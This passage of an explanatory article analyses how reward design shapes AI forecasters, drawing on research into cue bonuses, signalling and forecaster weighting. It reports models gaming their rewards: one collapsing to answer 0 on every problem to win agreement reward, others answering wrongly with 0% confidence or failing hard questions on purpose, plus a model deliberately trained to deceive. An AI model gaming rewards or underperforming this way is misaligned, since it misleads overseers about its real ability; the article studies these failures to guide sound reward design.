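Suppose a developer adds a bonus of k times extremity (on the 0 to 1 scale) to the Brier reward. For a forecaster who believes p and reports q, both above 50%, the part of the expected reward that depends on the report is

−(q − p)² + k(2q − 1)

This is highest at q = p + k. With k = 0.1, a belief of 70% becomes a report of 80%, and any belief of 90% or more becomes 100%. For beliefs below 50%, the best report is p − k. Someone who believes exactly 50% does best by reporting either 40% or 60%. A forecaster that followed the rule perfectly would never report a probability between 40% and 60%, and an organiser could notice the gap. Once k reaches 0.5, the best report is always 0% or 100%.

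A penalty for straying from the consensus has the opposite effect. If the penalty is m times the squared distance from a consensus c, the best report is

q = (p + mc) / (1 + m)

which is a weighted average of the belief and the consensus. A forecaster who believes 80% when the consensus is 60% should report 70% if m is 1, and 65% if m is 3. If everyone in a large group followed this rule, with the group's own average as the consensus, the average would stay where it was. But with m = 1 everyone would be half as far from it, and their proxy scores would fall to a quarter of their former values even though the group's forecast had not improved at all.

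Other cues can be faked with a smaller loss in accuracy. Moving a forecast one percentage point away from a round number worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0001, so any larger bonus for unround numbers would outweigh the loss. The Brier score doesn't depend on the explanation's text, so any bonus for base rates would reward adding one, as long as the forecast stays the same.

These calculations take the forecaster's belief as given, but a reward can also affect how hard a forecaster looks for evidence. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits a forecaster's avoidable loss into an information gap, from failing to find relevant evidence, and a reporting gap, from misstating what the evidence supports. Suppose a search would turn a belief of 50% into either 80% or 20%, with equal chance. Under the Brier reward alone, the search raises the expected reward by 0.09. Adding an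 extremity bonus with k = 0.1 increases that gain to 0.15, because a forecaster with evidence can collect more of the bonus for the same loss of accuracy.

This is a reason to reward extremity, but the developer could multiply the Brier reward by five thirds to create the same incentive to search without the exaggeration.

Training with a consensus penalty discourages a model from looking for evidence the crowd has missed. If the consensus stays at 50% and m is 1, the same search is worth only 0.045. In general, when the consensus starts at the forecaster's own belief, the penalty divides the value of new evidence by 1 + m.

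### Why a model may learn the cue first

Outcomes are a noisy guide to the right probability. On a question where that probability is 70%, the squared error of an 80% forecast is 0.05 lower than that of a 70% forecast if the event happens and 0.15 higher if it does not. On average the 80% forecast is worse by 0.01, but the standard deviation of the difference is 0.092, so the average loss reaches two standard errors only after about 340 independent questions. Sampling more forecasts on each question does not help, because they all share the same outcome.

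A bonus for a cue does not depend on how the question resolves. If two responses give the same probability and only one mentions a base rate, the bonus is the only difference between their rewards, so the response with the base rate always earns more. The advantage of showing a cue is less clear when the cue is an extreme or unround probability, because changing the probability also changes the Brier score, which depends on the outcome. A developer could remove that dependence by leaving outcomes out of the reward, as someone training on questions that resolve in 2060 would have to, but the reward would then no longer directly favour accuracy.

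Cues also apply to every question, unlike most forecasting knowledge. Turtel and colleagues trained each model on 6,400 questions, in 200 steps of 32. A bonus for mentioning base rates would push a model in the same direction on all of them. That many questions would also be enough to reveal a general habit of exaggerating by ten points. But if 100 of them concerned central banks, a ten-point error confined to those would worsen the average score on them by 0.01, with a standard error of 0.009, which is hard to tell from chance.

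This argument predicts only what a model learns early in training. With enough resolved questions, a model trained on the Brier score plus a small bonus for mentioning base rates could become an excellent forecaster that always mentions one. This would not hurt its accuracy, but readers could no longer use the mention of a base rate to tell its good forecasts from its bad ones.

### Extreme forecasts without an extremity bonus

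A training algorithm can also produce extreme forecasts even when the reward is proper. Many versions divide each group's rewards by their standard deviation to give every question a similar influence on the model. Ye and colleagues prove that subtracting the group's average keeps the honest report as the target, but dividing by the standard deviation can move the target away from it.

Suppose the right probability is 70% and the sampled forecasts cluster tightly around 70%. If the event happens, a one-point difference between two forecasts changes the Brier score by about 0.006. If it doesn't, the same difference changes the score by about 0.014. Rewards therefore vary 2.33 times as much when the event doesn't happen. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation removes this difference, which gives questions where the event happened 2.33 times too much influence. The algorithm behaves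 as if the odds were 5.4 to 1 instead of 2.33 to 1, or a probability of 84.5% instead of 70%.

As the forecasts rise towards 84.5%, the imbalance grows and the target rises to about 93%. Under these assumptions, the process ends only at 100%. In practice, algorithms add a small constant to the standard deviation, which weakens the effect once the forecasts are nearly identical. Ye and colleagues also point out that the distortion need not be overconfidence. With more than two possible outcomes, it can flatten a forecast or move probability from one outcome to another.

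They trained an open model, GLM-4.5-Air, to search for news and forecast the same events on several dates before resolution. In training, they subtracted only the group's average. The model's Brier score on their main benchmark fell from 0.366 to 0.313 (both figures halved to fit the 0 to 1 scale). In their test, dividing by the standard deviation made the probabilities worse but had little effect on how often the model's favoured outcome was right, so a developer who checked only accuracy would miss the problem.

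### Five proper scores and five sets of habits

The five proper scoring rules that Turtel and colleagues used as rewards penalise errors differently across the probability scale. The expected Brier penalty for an error of a given size is the same at every probability. For small errors, the expected logarithmic penalty is proportional to 1 / (p(1 − p)), where p is the right probability, so it is about five times as large for a one-point error at 5% as for one at 50%. A third rule concentrates on errors near 50% and penalises a small error at 5% about a hundred-thousandth as much as one at 50%. A fourth puts more weight on errors at low probabilities. The fifth, the spherical score, divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(q² + (1 − q)²), where q is the forecast.

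The researchers kept the starting model, the questions and the number of training steps the same. They used a statistical model to estimate how much of each improvement came from less bias (probabilities that are too high or too low overall), less noise (variation unrelated to the outcome) and more information (variation that tracks the outcome). The table gives each contribution as a percentage of the original model's Brier score. A negative figure means the trained model did worse on that component.

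| Reward | Brier score | Less bias | Less noise | More information | Average response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.165 | 5.8 | 0.4 | 3.7 | 1,089 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.165 | 6.1 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 454 |
| Spherical score | 0.168 | 6.4 | −0.4 | 2.2 | 363 |
| Emphasis on low probabilities | 0.168 | 6.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 790 |
| Emphasis near 50% | 0.173 | 3.7 | −1.6 | 3.7 | 2,692 |

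Reduced bias accounts for the largest share of the improvement in every model except the last, where reduced bias and increased information contribute about equally. This fits the noise argument, since a general tendency to give probabilities that are too high shows up across thousands of questions.

The models trained on the Brier and logarithmic scores were almost equally accurate, but the Brier-trained model gained more information, while the log-trained model became steadier. A scorer that rewarded consistency between runs would probably favour the log-trained model. Yet when the researchers took the median of five forecasts per question, the Brier-trained model was slightly more accurate, at 0.161 against 0.163, where lower is better.

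Differences this small can come from chance. Turtel and colleagues repeated the training three times with each of these two rewards, and this time the logarithmic score did better on average, with 0.1651 against 0.1662 for the Brier score. Individual runs ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682. The difference in profiles was more stable. Training on the Brier score again gave more information, and training on the logarithmic score gave less bias and noise. The other three rewards had only one run each, so their profiles are less certain.

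None of the rewards explicitly included length, but the five models' average responses ranged from 363 to 2,692 tokens (words or parts of words). The model with the longest responses was the least accurate, so ranking the models by response length would have put the worst forecaster first.

If rewards that are highest for the same report can produce such different habits, a bonus that changes which report scores highest should have at least as much influence. This is an inference, because Turtel and colleagues and Ye and colleagues both rewarded accuracy. Other researchers have trained models on agreement or stated confidence, but in mathematics, science and question answering, where the answers already exist. None of these teams trained a forecaster on surface cues.

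### Rewarding agreement

A developer without an answer key can reward a model for agreeing with itself. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) had a model answer each problem 16 times and treated the most common answer as correct. Each response received a reward of 1 if it matched that answer and 0 otherwise.

The two versions of a small mathematics model improved, but most of the other models eventually failed. One that failed, Qwen2.5-3B, improved at first on science problems, then collapsed after about 500 training steps. By step 846, its final answer to every problem was 0. In one example, it correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then answered 0 and received the full reward because all its other responses also ended in 0.

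A forecaster rewarded for staying close to the average of its own forecasts could do the same by saying 50% every time.

Rahman and colleagues also rewarded the model for being certain about each word as it wrote, which is roughly like rewarding extreme forecasts without checking outcomes. Models trained this way collapsed in every setting they tested. Rewarding agreement by majority vote worked better for models that started with more relevant knowledge. One small Llama model failed in its standard form but improved under the majority-vote reward when the researchers first trained it on worked solutions to mathematics problems. It improved more when they had also trained it on extra mathematical text.

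Agreement with other models is harder to manipulate because the model in training cannot change their answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) tested a simpler kind of training on 6,000 school mathematics problems. A model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and Liu trained it to imitate up to two whose answers matched a target. The target was the model's own majority answer, the consensus of three other models, or the true answer. The table shows how accuracy changed on a separate set of 500 harder problems.

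| Target | Smaller model (1.5 billion parameters) | Larger model (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Own majority answer | +1.5 points | +9.0 points |
| Consensus of other models | +4.5 | +8.5 |
| True answers | +5.5 | +10.5 |

Using the consensus of other models gave about four fifths of the gain from using true answers in both cases. For the larger model, its own majority answer worked just as well, presumably because that model was already right more often. Liu ran each version only once, so a half-point difference between two versions means little. The model also went through only one round of imitation, so it had much less opportunity to drift than in the hundreds of steps that ended in collapse for Rahman and colleagues.

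Consensus works well in mathematics partly because models that get a problem wrong tend to give different answers. In separate tests, Liu found that four models never all gave the same wrong answer on 60 competition problems, but they did on 3% of graduate science questions and on 14% of multiple-choice questions that mostly had ten options. When models have fewer answers to choose from, their mistakes coincide more often. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so models that get it wrong always agree. The errors that AI forecasters share would make a wrong consensus even more common.

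### When wrong rewards still teach the right thing

Majority votes can teach a model something even though they only return an answer it already gives. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains this in terms of the whole batch of problems. Each problem pushes the model in some direction, and training follows the sum of the pushes. In the paper's measurements, a problem's own push accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to that problem. A wrong reward therefore does little harm by itself, and the harm depends on whether wrong rewards on different problems push the model in the same direction.

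If B pushes have equal strength and their average alignment is ρ, the strength of their sum is proportional to

√(B × (1 + (B − 1)ρ))

When 256 pushes are unrelated (ρ = 0), their sum is 16 times as strong as one push. With an alignment of only 0.02, the sum is about 40 times as strong. Wilson and colleagues measured an alignment close to this for true rewards on problems that the model usually got right. A larger batch therefore reduces the effect of unrelated errors but not of errors that share a direction.

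To test this, they made some of the rewards for one model's responses wrong. In one version they chose the wrong rewards at random. In the other they chose them by length, withholding rewards from the longest correct responses and giving them to the shortest incorrect ones. The table shows how closely the resulting update matched the update from true rewards. A figure of 1 means the two updates had the same direction, 0 means they were unrelated, and a negative figure means they were partly opposed. Figures above 1 reflect sampling error.

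| Share of wrong rewards | Chosen at random | Chosen by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Wrong majority votes behaved like random errors, and the update from majority voting had a similarity of 0.997 to the true update. Rewarding length alone produced an update with a similarity of −0.415. A reward model that another team had trained to predict which responses people prefer was slightly below majority voting, at 0.982, because it favoured the same kinds of response on every problem.

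This is probably the closest evidence on what a cue bonus would do. A bonus for extreme forecasts or long explanations is a shared rule, since it rewards the same kind of response on every question. Forecast outcomes are more like random errors, because a surprise on one question usually has nothing to do with a surprise on the next. If the comparison holds, a forecaster could learn more from a large set of noisy outcomes than from a cue score that is right more often but always wrong in the same way.

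Although the updates matched at each step, the resulting models were not equally good. Before training, the most common of the model's 64 answers was right on 74.7% of test problems. After 20 steps, this rose to 77.2% with majority-vote rewards and 84.5% with true rewards. Errors from successive steps had a slight common direction, so they added up. Twenty steps is also a short run. The collapse that Rahman and colleagues saw came after about 500.

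### Rewarding well-calibrated confidence

Rewarding calibration can also go wrong, though it seems safer than rewarding confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained models to answer a question and say how likely the answer was to be right. If the reward is only the negative Brier score of that confidence, the model can maximize its reward by deliberately answering wrongly and reporting 0%. In their experiments, accuracy fell almost to zero, and some responses just said "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

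Adding 1 point for a correct answer fixes this. A model with a chance p of being right, and honest about it, then expects

p − p(1 − p) = p²

which rises with p, so it always pays to give the best answer available. If the developer doubles the Brier penalty, the expected reward becomes p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%. On hard questions, the model would then do better to fail on purpose and collect 0.

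Tan and colleagues tested this with questions about supplied documents, some of which they had removed to make the questions harder.

| Reward | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correct answers and Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correct answers and double Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

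The double penalty did proportionally the most damage on the hard questions, as the formula predicts. The same reward left accuracy unchanged on one set of mathematics problems and reduced it to almost zero on another.

The Brier score works as the only reward for forecasting because a forecaster usually can't control whether an event happens. But a forecaster that can choose its questions can improve its score by picking ones whose answers are nearly certain. Comparing responses only with others on the same question removes that advantage. A forecaster could also avoid a Brier penalty by declining to answer. Turtel and colleagues prevented this by penalising any response without a readable probability at least as heavily as the worst possible forecast.

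### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

Peer prediction offers a way to use other models' answers without simply rewarding agreement. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score an answer by how much it helps a separate model, which they call the expert, predict what other models will say. The score is

log P(other answer, given this answer) − log P(other answer)

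If the expert gives another model's answer a 50% chance before reading this model's answer and an 80% chance afterward, the score is ln(0.8 / 0.5) = 0.47. If reading it changes nothing, the score is 0. A model that answered 0 to every problem would therefore get a score of 0 once the expert expected that answer.

Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then used these scores to repair it. For each question, they trained it to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one. The model regained most of the truthfulness it had lost, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on a judge model's ratings worked less well, even when the judge was about 50 times larger than the expert. In their evaluation tests, judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

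The method's theoretical guarantee depends on the strong assumption that all the models and the expert start with the same beliefs about how answers are related. Under that assumption, honest answering is an equilibrium, which means that no model can gain by being the only one to change its strategy. No other equilibrium gives the models a higher reward. When their beliefs differ, the guarantee holds approximately in a large and varied group.

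Forecasters who share a source of information would be a problem for this method too. If two forecasters copy the same market price, each one's forecast helps to predict the other's, so both earn a reward for copying. Showing the expert the price first would remove that reward, because the expert could then predict the copied forecasts without reading either one.

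## How much weight a cue deserves once forecasters respond to it

If rewarding a cue makes forecasters show more of it, an organiser should allow for that when deciding how much weight to give the cue. Employers, lenders and search engines face the same problem, because they also judge by features that people can change. Economists and computer scientists have worked out when such features stay informative and how far to rely on them.

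### Signals that cost the skilled less

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes an employer who cannot observe how productive applicants are. One group of applicants would produce work worth 1, and the other would produce work worth 2. Education does not affect productivity in this example, but y units of it cost the first group y and the second group only y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else.

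An applicant from either group gains 1 by reaching the education threshold, y*. Reaching it costs a less productive applicant y*, which is worthwhile only if y* is below 1, and a more productive applicant y*/2, which is worthwhile only if y* is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups perfectly. If software let less productive applicants study at the same cost as more productive ones, everyone would enrol if the threshold were below 2 and nobody would if it were above 2, so the employer could no longer use education to tell the groups apart.

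To indicate ability, a signal must be easier for more capable people to produce, not just hard for everyone. Spence distinguishes signals, which applicants can change, from fixed attributes such as age, which he calls indices. Surface cues are signals in this sense. A forecaster's record on resolved questions is closer to an index, since nobody can go back and change it.

On the job platform Freelancer.com, where applicants send a short written proposal with their bid, AI seems to have removed the difference in effort that made tailored proposals informative. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used a language model to measure how closely each proposal matched the job. Before language models were common, raising this measure by one standard deviation improved an applicant's chances as much as cutting the bid by $26, with bids ranging from $30 to $250. Tailored proposals took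 more effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After language models spread, tailoring no longer predicted completion. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, closer tailoring was associated with less effort.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the launch of that tool in April 2023. Using it made letters more tailored by 1.31 standard deviations, and people who had previously written less tailored letters gained the most. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and hearing back from the employer fell by 52%. It fell even for letters written without the tool, presumably because employers could not tell them apart from the others. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, whose correlation with replies rose by 22%. Some of these changes may be due to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a month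 before the tool. Replies reflect employers' beliefs, so the finding about completed jobs is a closer parallel to forecast accuracy.

*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models applicants who can offer both written work, which AI can help produce, and evidence that AI cannot easily replace, such as a supervised work trial. As imitation gets cheaper, strong applicants need more impressive written work to stand out. If the recognition isn't worth the extra effort, strong and weak applicants may submit the same thing. Enough evidence that AI cannot easily replace separates them again, but requiring more of it can backfire, because the AI provider may switch from serving strong applicants to serving weak ones, leaving the employer with less information.

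### Publishing a rule that people will try to pass

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, but wants to judge them by their original features. The Contestant sees the rule and can spend money or effort to change their features before the Jury applies it. For example, the number of books in a child's home predicts success at school, but if schools used it for admissions, parents could buy books that nobody reads.

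A jury that knows how hard it is to fake a good explanation can raise the passing score to compensate. Suppose an organiser wants forecasters whose honest explanations would earn at least 60 points out of 100, and forecasters are willing to fake up to ten points to get in. A passing score of 70 then selects the forecasters the organiser wants, because those with honest scores between 60 and 70 pad their explanations to reach it and those below 60 don't find it worthwhile. But if some forecasters can fake 40 points as easily as others fake ten, no passing score will work for both groups.

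Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for a broad class of costs that includes the example of the books. For costs in general, they prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this to finding a locally best rule, one that no small change would improve. These results concern the hardest cases. An organiser choosing weights for three or four cues could probably try many combinations, if they had a reasonable estimate of how forecasters would respond.

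Keeping the rule secret is not a reliable alternative. Hardt and colleagues point out that secrets leak and that outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions. A developer who uses the scorer as a training reward gives the model thousands of such decisions to learn from.

### Choosing the weight

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out how strongly a decision should depend on a feature that people can manipulate. In a simple version of their model, forecasters' skill s has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. An organiser estimates it by multiplying a cue by a weight w. Raising the cue by b earns a forecaster wb and costs b²/(2g), where g is larger for people who find faking easier. The best choice is b = wg, so the organiser sees

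cue = s + wg

Doubling the weight therefore doubles the faking. If everyone has the same g, the organiser can subtract the common shift and recover skill exactly. Information is lost only because people shift by different amounts. Suppose g has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to skill, and the organiser subtracts the average shift. The mean squared error of the skill estimate is then

(1 − w)² + w⁴

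The first term is the error from giving real skill too little weight, and the second is the error from faking. The table also shows the case where the standard deviation of g is three times as large, which makes the second term 9w⁴.

| How the organiser chooses the weight | Weight | Error | Weight (g varies three times as much) | Error (g varies three times as much) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the cue | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
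| Use data from before anyone faked | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Refit until the weight is stable | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Commit to the best weight in advance | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

Before anyone fakes the cue, it equals skill, so a weight of 1 looks right from the data. Once forecasters respond to that weight, using the cue is no better than ignoring it, and when g varies more, using it is nine times worse.

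An organiser who notices the problem can refit the weight to new data. After forecasters have responded to a weight of w, the best-fitting weight is 1/(1 + w²). Starting from 1, successive refits give 0.5, 0.8 and 0.61, and eventually settle at 0.68. That weight fits the data it produces, but a slightly lower one would still be better, because the fit would be only a little worse while the reduction in faking would make the cue noticeably more informative.

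The best weight, 0.59, is hard to stick to because, in data collected while using it, a weight of 0.74 appears better. Raising the weight to 0.74 would cut the error to 0.26 at first, but the error would rise to 0.37 once forecasters responded.

Frankel and Kartik use a more general model, which adds a parameter for how easy the feature is to manipulate and allows skill and g to be correlated. When that parameter is 1 and there is no correlation, their formula reduces to the one above, and they report the same weights of 0.68 and 0.59.

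A variance of 1 could arise if half the entrants in a tournament never fake and the other half have a g of 2. Mixing people who ignore the score with models trained on it could therefore cause more trouble than running a tournament of similarly trained models, because the organiser could subtract the shift those models share. That correction stops working if the cue has a maximum. For example, if every forecaster avoids multiples of 5%, aggreCAT gives them all the same granularity weight, so the weight no longer distinguishes them.

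Spence's condition holds when skilled forecasters find the cue easier to produce, which makes the correlation between skill and g positive. If that correlation is 0.5, the error at the best weight falls from 0.29 to 0.15. If unskilled forecasters find the cue easier to produce and the correlation is −0.5, the error rises to 0.43.

The advice to use a lower weight than refitting would reach can also reverse if the organiser partly wants to measure how strongly forecasters respond to incentives, perhaps because responding reflects diligence. In the basic case, the advice reverses once responsiveness counts for more than about 38% of the target.

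### Allowing for imperfect cues

The simple model assumes that the cue measures skill perfectly until someone fakes it, but no real cue does. Suppose instead that the cue's correlation with skill is 0.60, about as strong as the correlation for closeness to the consensus in the Good Judgment Project sample. Without faking, the best weight is 0.36 and the error is 0.64.

If g has a standard deviation of 1, keeping that weight raises the error only to 0.66, because a small weight gives forecasters little reason to fake. If the standard deviation is 10, the error rises to 2.3, more than twice the error from ignoring the cue. Changing the weight to 0.14, the best value in that case, brings the error down to 0.81. So an organiser can keep using an imperfect cue if forecasters differ only modestly in how easily they can fake it, but needs to cut the weight sharply if some have software that makes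 faking almost effortless.

### What each cue costs to show

The table applies Spence's condition to each cue by comparing what unskilled and skilled forecasters must give up to show it. Numerical entries are expected increases in the Brier score.

| Cue | Price without skill | Is it cheaper with skill? |
|---|---|---|
| Unround probabilities | 0.0001 per question | No |
| Forecasts far from 50% | 0.12 for saying 84.5% about a coin toss | Yes, free if the evidence supports 84.5% |
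| Closeness to a visible consensus | None, and often an improvement | No, it can cost more |
| Closeness to a hidden consensus | A reasonably good forecast | Usually, unless the crowd shares a mistake |
| Frequent small updates | About 0.003 on a typical question | Not for software |
| Coherent probabilities | Some arithmetic | Not for software |
| Base rates and opposing arguments | Time for a person, seconds for a model | Probably for people, hardly for models |

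Extremity meets the condition only if someone eventually scores the forecasts and the forecaster cares about the score. An uninformed forecaster may lose nothing by saying 84.5% on a question that will resolve in 2100.

Even when forecasts are scored, forecasters who care less about accuracy will exaggerate more. The extremity bonus described earlier moves a belief of 70% to a report of 80%. Someone who cares half as much about the Brier score would move by 20 points, so a report of 80% could come from a belief of 70% or 60%. If everyone cared equally, the organiser could undo the exaggeration by moving reports back ten points, except for those that had reached 0% or 100%.

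When forecasters can see the consensus, copying it makes only the better-informed ones less accurate, which is the opposite of what would make closeness to the consensus a reliable cue of skill. A reward for closeness therefore attracts the forecasters with the least to add. If the consensus is hidden, the easiest way to get close to it may be to forecast well.

People who already follow a subject probably need less time to update their forecasts often and write careful explanations. Language models largely remove that difference, much as they did for job applications.

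### When learning the cue improves the forecast

Frankel and Kartik treat any effort to raise the cue as faking, but some of that effort may make people better at the task. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, give the example of a teacher who grades a test and homework. A student can study, which helps with both, or can cheat on the test or copy the homework.

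Suppose a student is graded on two pieces of work. An hour of cheating produces three units of progress on one, an hour of copying produces three units on the other, and an hour of studying produces two units on each. Replacing an hour of study takes 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, so the teacher can balance the marks to make studying the student's best choice. If an hour of study produces only one unit on each, the student can replace it with 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, and no grading scheme that rewards higher marks will persuade the student to spend any time studying.

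Research helps a forecaster write better explanations and make better updates. But if a program can imitate both almost instantly, research won't be worth the effort for forecasters rewarded only on those two cues, however the cues are weighted. Adding a score on resolved questions can make it worthwhile, because the imitation doesn't improve that score. The organiser would have to give the score enough weight and use enough questions to keep luck from dominating it.

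Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish gaming from improvement by cause and effect. Gaming changes a person's score without changing the quality the score is meant to predict, while improvement changes both. Suppose an employer favours programmers who contribute to open-source projects. This rule encourages improvement if contributing builds skill, but gaming if skilled programmers simply contribute more. The correlation between contributions and skill could be the same in both cases. Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that encourage improvement is at least as hard as working out which features cause which.

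In the Good Judgment Project, people who used more comparison classes for base rates were more accurate, but this doesn't show that using them improved accuracy. People judged on their explanations used more comparison classes without a matching gain in accuracy, so they probably added some just to make their explanations look better.

Rewarding forecasters for mentioning base rates could still encourage real research if finding a base rate is easier than inventing one. In an example by Miller and colleagues, a rule that depends only on a symptom of quality leads to real improvement because changing the symptom and its cause together is easier than changing the symptom alone. A person may find it easier to look up how often coups succeed than to make up a convincing figure, but a language model can make one up effortlessly, so an organiser would need to check its figures against sources.

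Training a model to use base rates might improve its forecasts. A developer could test this by training several copies of a model on the same resolved questions, with the Brier score as the reward, and giving half of them a bonus for using base rates. If the copies with the bonus forecast later questions more accurately than the others, the bonus has improved their forecasting as well as increasing their use of base rates.

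Real improvement justifies a larger weight. If half of each forecaster's shift in the simple model is a genuine gain in skill, the error in estimating their new skill is

(1 − w)² + w²(½ − w)²

The best weight rises from 0.59 to about 0.78, and the error falls from 0.29 to 0.10. If the whole shift is genuine, a weight of 1 gives an error of zero.

A cue can also be worth teaching even if every forecaster then shows it and it no longer deserves any weight.

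## Weighting methods that withstand imitation

An organiser can test a weighting scheme before any imitator appears by altering one forecaster's record in a way that adds no knowledge, then recalculating the weight. The weight should not rise when the organiser randomly shifts each forecast by a percentage point, moves it away from 50% with the extremizing formula, or replaces it with the consensus. These three alterations cover the cues that are easiest to fake.

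The stretch test is fair only to forecasters who are already calibrated. Stretching improves a timid forecaster's predictions, and that forecaster then deserves more weight. Copying may also improve a weak forecaster's accuracy, but it shouldn't increase their weight because it adds no new information to the crowd's forecast.

Forecasters can be weighted by closeness to their peers using 1 / (0.01 + proxy score), where the 0.01 keeps the weight finite for someone who matches the consensus exactly. Suppose the consensus is 80% and a calibrated forecaster says 70%.

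| Alteration | Forecast | Proxy score | Weight compared with honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0.0100 | 1.00 |
| Jitter | 69% or 71% | 0.0101 | 0.99 |
| Stretch (constant of 2) | 84.5% | 0.0020 | 1.66 |
| Copy | 80% | 0 | 2.00 |

The proxy weight passes only the jitter test. Stretching raises the weight by two thirds, even though the forecaster's expected Brier score worsens from 0.210 to 0.231. With a consensus of 60%, stretching would have lowered the weight. Extremizing the consensus first, as Witkowski and colleagues did, makes this failure more common because it leaves more forecasters less extreme than the consensus.

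### Track records, pulled towards equal weights

Weights based on outcomes pass the jitter and stretch tests on average, since both alterations worsen a calibrated forecaster's Brier score. With few resolved questions, though, they mostly reward luck. The usual remedy is to mix the weight a record has earned with an equal share:

weight = λ × (earned weight) + (1 − λ) / N, where λ = n / (n + k)

Here N is the number of forecasters, n is the number of resolved questions, and k is the number of questions at which skill and luck account for equal shares of the differences between scores. In the Good Judgment Project sample, scores on random halves of about 56 questions each correlated at 0.74. Setting 56 / (56 + k) equal to 0.74 gives a rough value of 20 for k. With k at 20, among ten forecasters, someone whose record alone would earn 40% of the weight gets 16% after five resolved questions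 and 35% after 100.

Organisers can also collect outcomes quickly by asking experts test questions whose answers the organisers already know. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed 530 experts' answers to 580 such questions from their own fields. Weighting the experts' answers by performance gave better combined point predictions than weighting them equally.

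Weighting forecasters by track record fails the copying test, because a poor forecaster can gain weight by copying the consensus. In the earlier example, where the consensus was 60% and the right probability was 80%, copying would improve the misinformed forecaster's expected score from 0.32 to 0.20 (lower is better). The crowd would then count the consensus twice. Organisers should also base weights on scores rather than ranks, because rewarding rank encourages forecasters to gamble.

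### What the crowd loses without a person

Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, weight people by how much they improve the crowd:

1. Average everyone's forecasts on a resolved question and score the result.
2. Remove one person, average again and compare the two scores.
3. Average the difference over all the questions that person answered.
4. Give no weight to people whose average contribution is zero or negative, and weight the rest in proportion to their contributions.

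Contribution weights pass the copying test because a forecaster who copies the average of the other forecasts leaves that average unchanged, so their contribution is zero.

Suppose there are J forecasters, the others average c, this person says p and the right probability is θ. The expected improvement in the crowd's Brier score is

2(θ − c)(p − c) / J − (p − c)² / J²

In a large crowd, the first part dominates. It equals the cross term that proxy scores omit, divided by −J, and is positive when a forecaster moves from the consensus towards the truth.

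This measure also needs fewer questions than a comparison of Brier scores. If one forecaster always gives the true probability and the consensus is always ten points off, the gap between their Brier scores takes about 400 questions with 50/50 odds to reach two standard errors. The contribution takes about 100, because it is twice as large relative to its random variation.

Budescu and Chen tested the method on a public website where volunteers forecast current events. They analysed forecasts from 420 people who had each forecast at least ten of 104 events, and predicted each event using weights calculated from the other events. The scores below are on the 0 to 1 scale.

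| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Contribution weights | 0.117 |
| Equal weights, positive contributors only | 0.135 |
| Equal weights, all 420 people | 0.163 |
| Past-score weights, about 220 people | 0.199 |
| Past-score weights, all 420 people | 0.227 |

Past-score weights did worse than no weights. These people forecast only 23 events each on average and chose which ones, so high weights may have gone to people who were lucky or picked easy questions. In a stricter test, Budescu and Chen predicted 90 new events, updating the weights as each one resolved. Contribution weights improved the score from 0.164 to 0.121 and beat the simple average on 71 events, but on the 16 economic events they worsened the score from 0.163 to 0.214.

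Contribution weights had a smaller advantage over past-score weights in the Good Judgment Project, and almost none in one group. Chen, Lakshmikanth and colleagues report in *Good Judgment Project and the Contribution Weighted Model* that among untrained individuals in one season, equal weights scored 0.120, past-score weights 0.093 and contribution weights 0.059. Among teams without a facilitator the following season, the scores were 0.047, 0.043 and 0.042. Team members discuss their reasons, so probably fewer of them hold information that the others lack.

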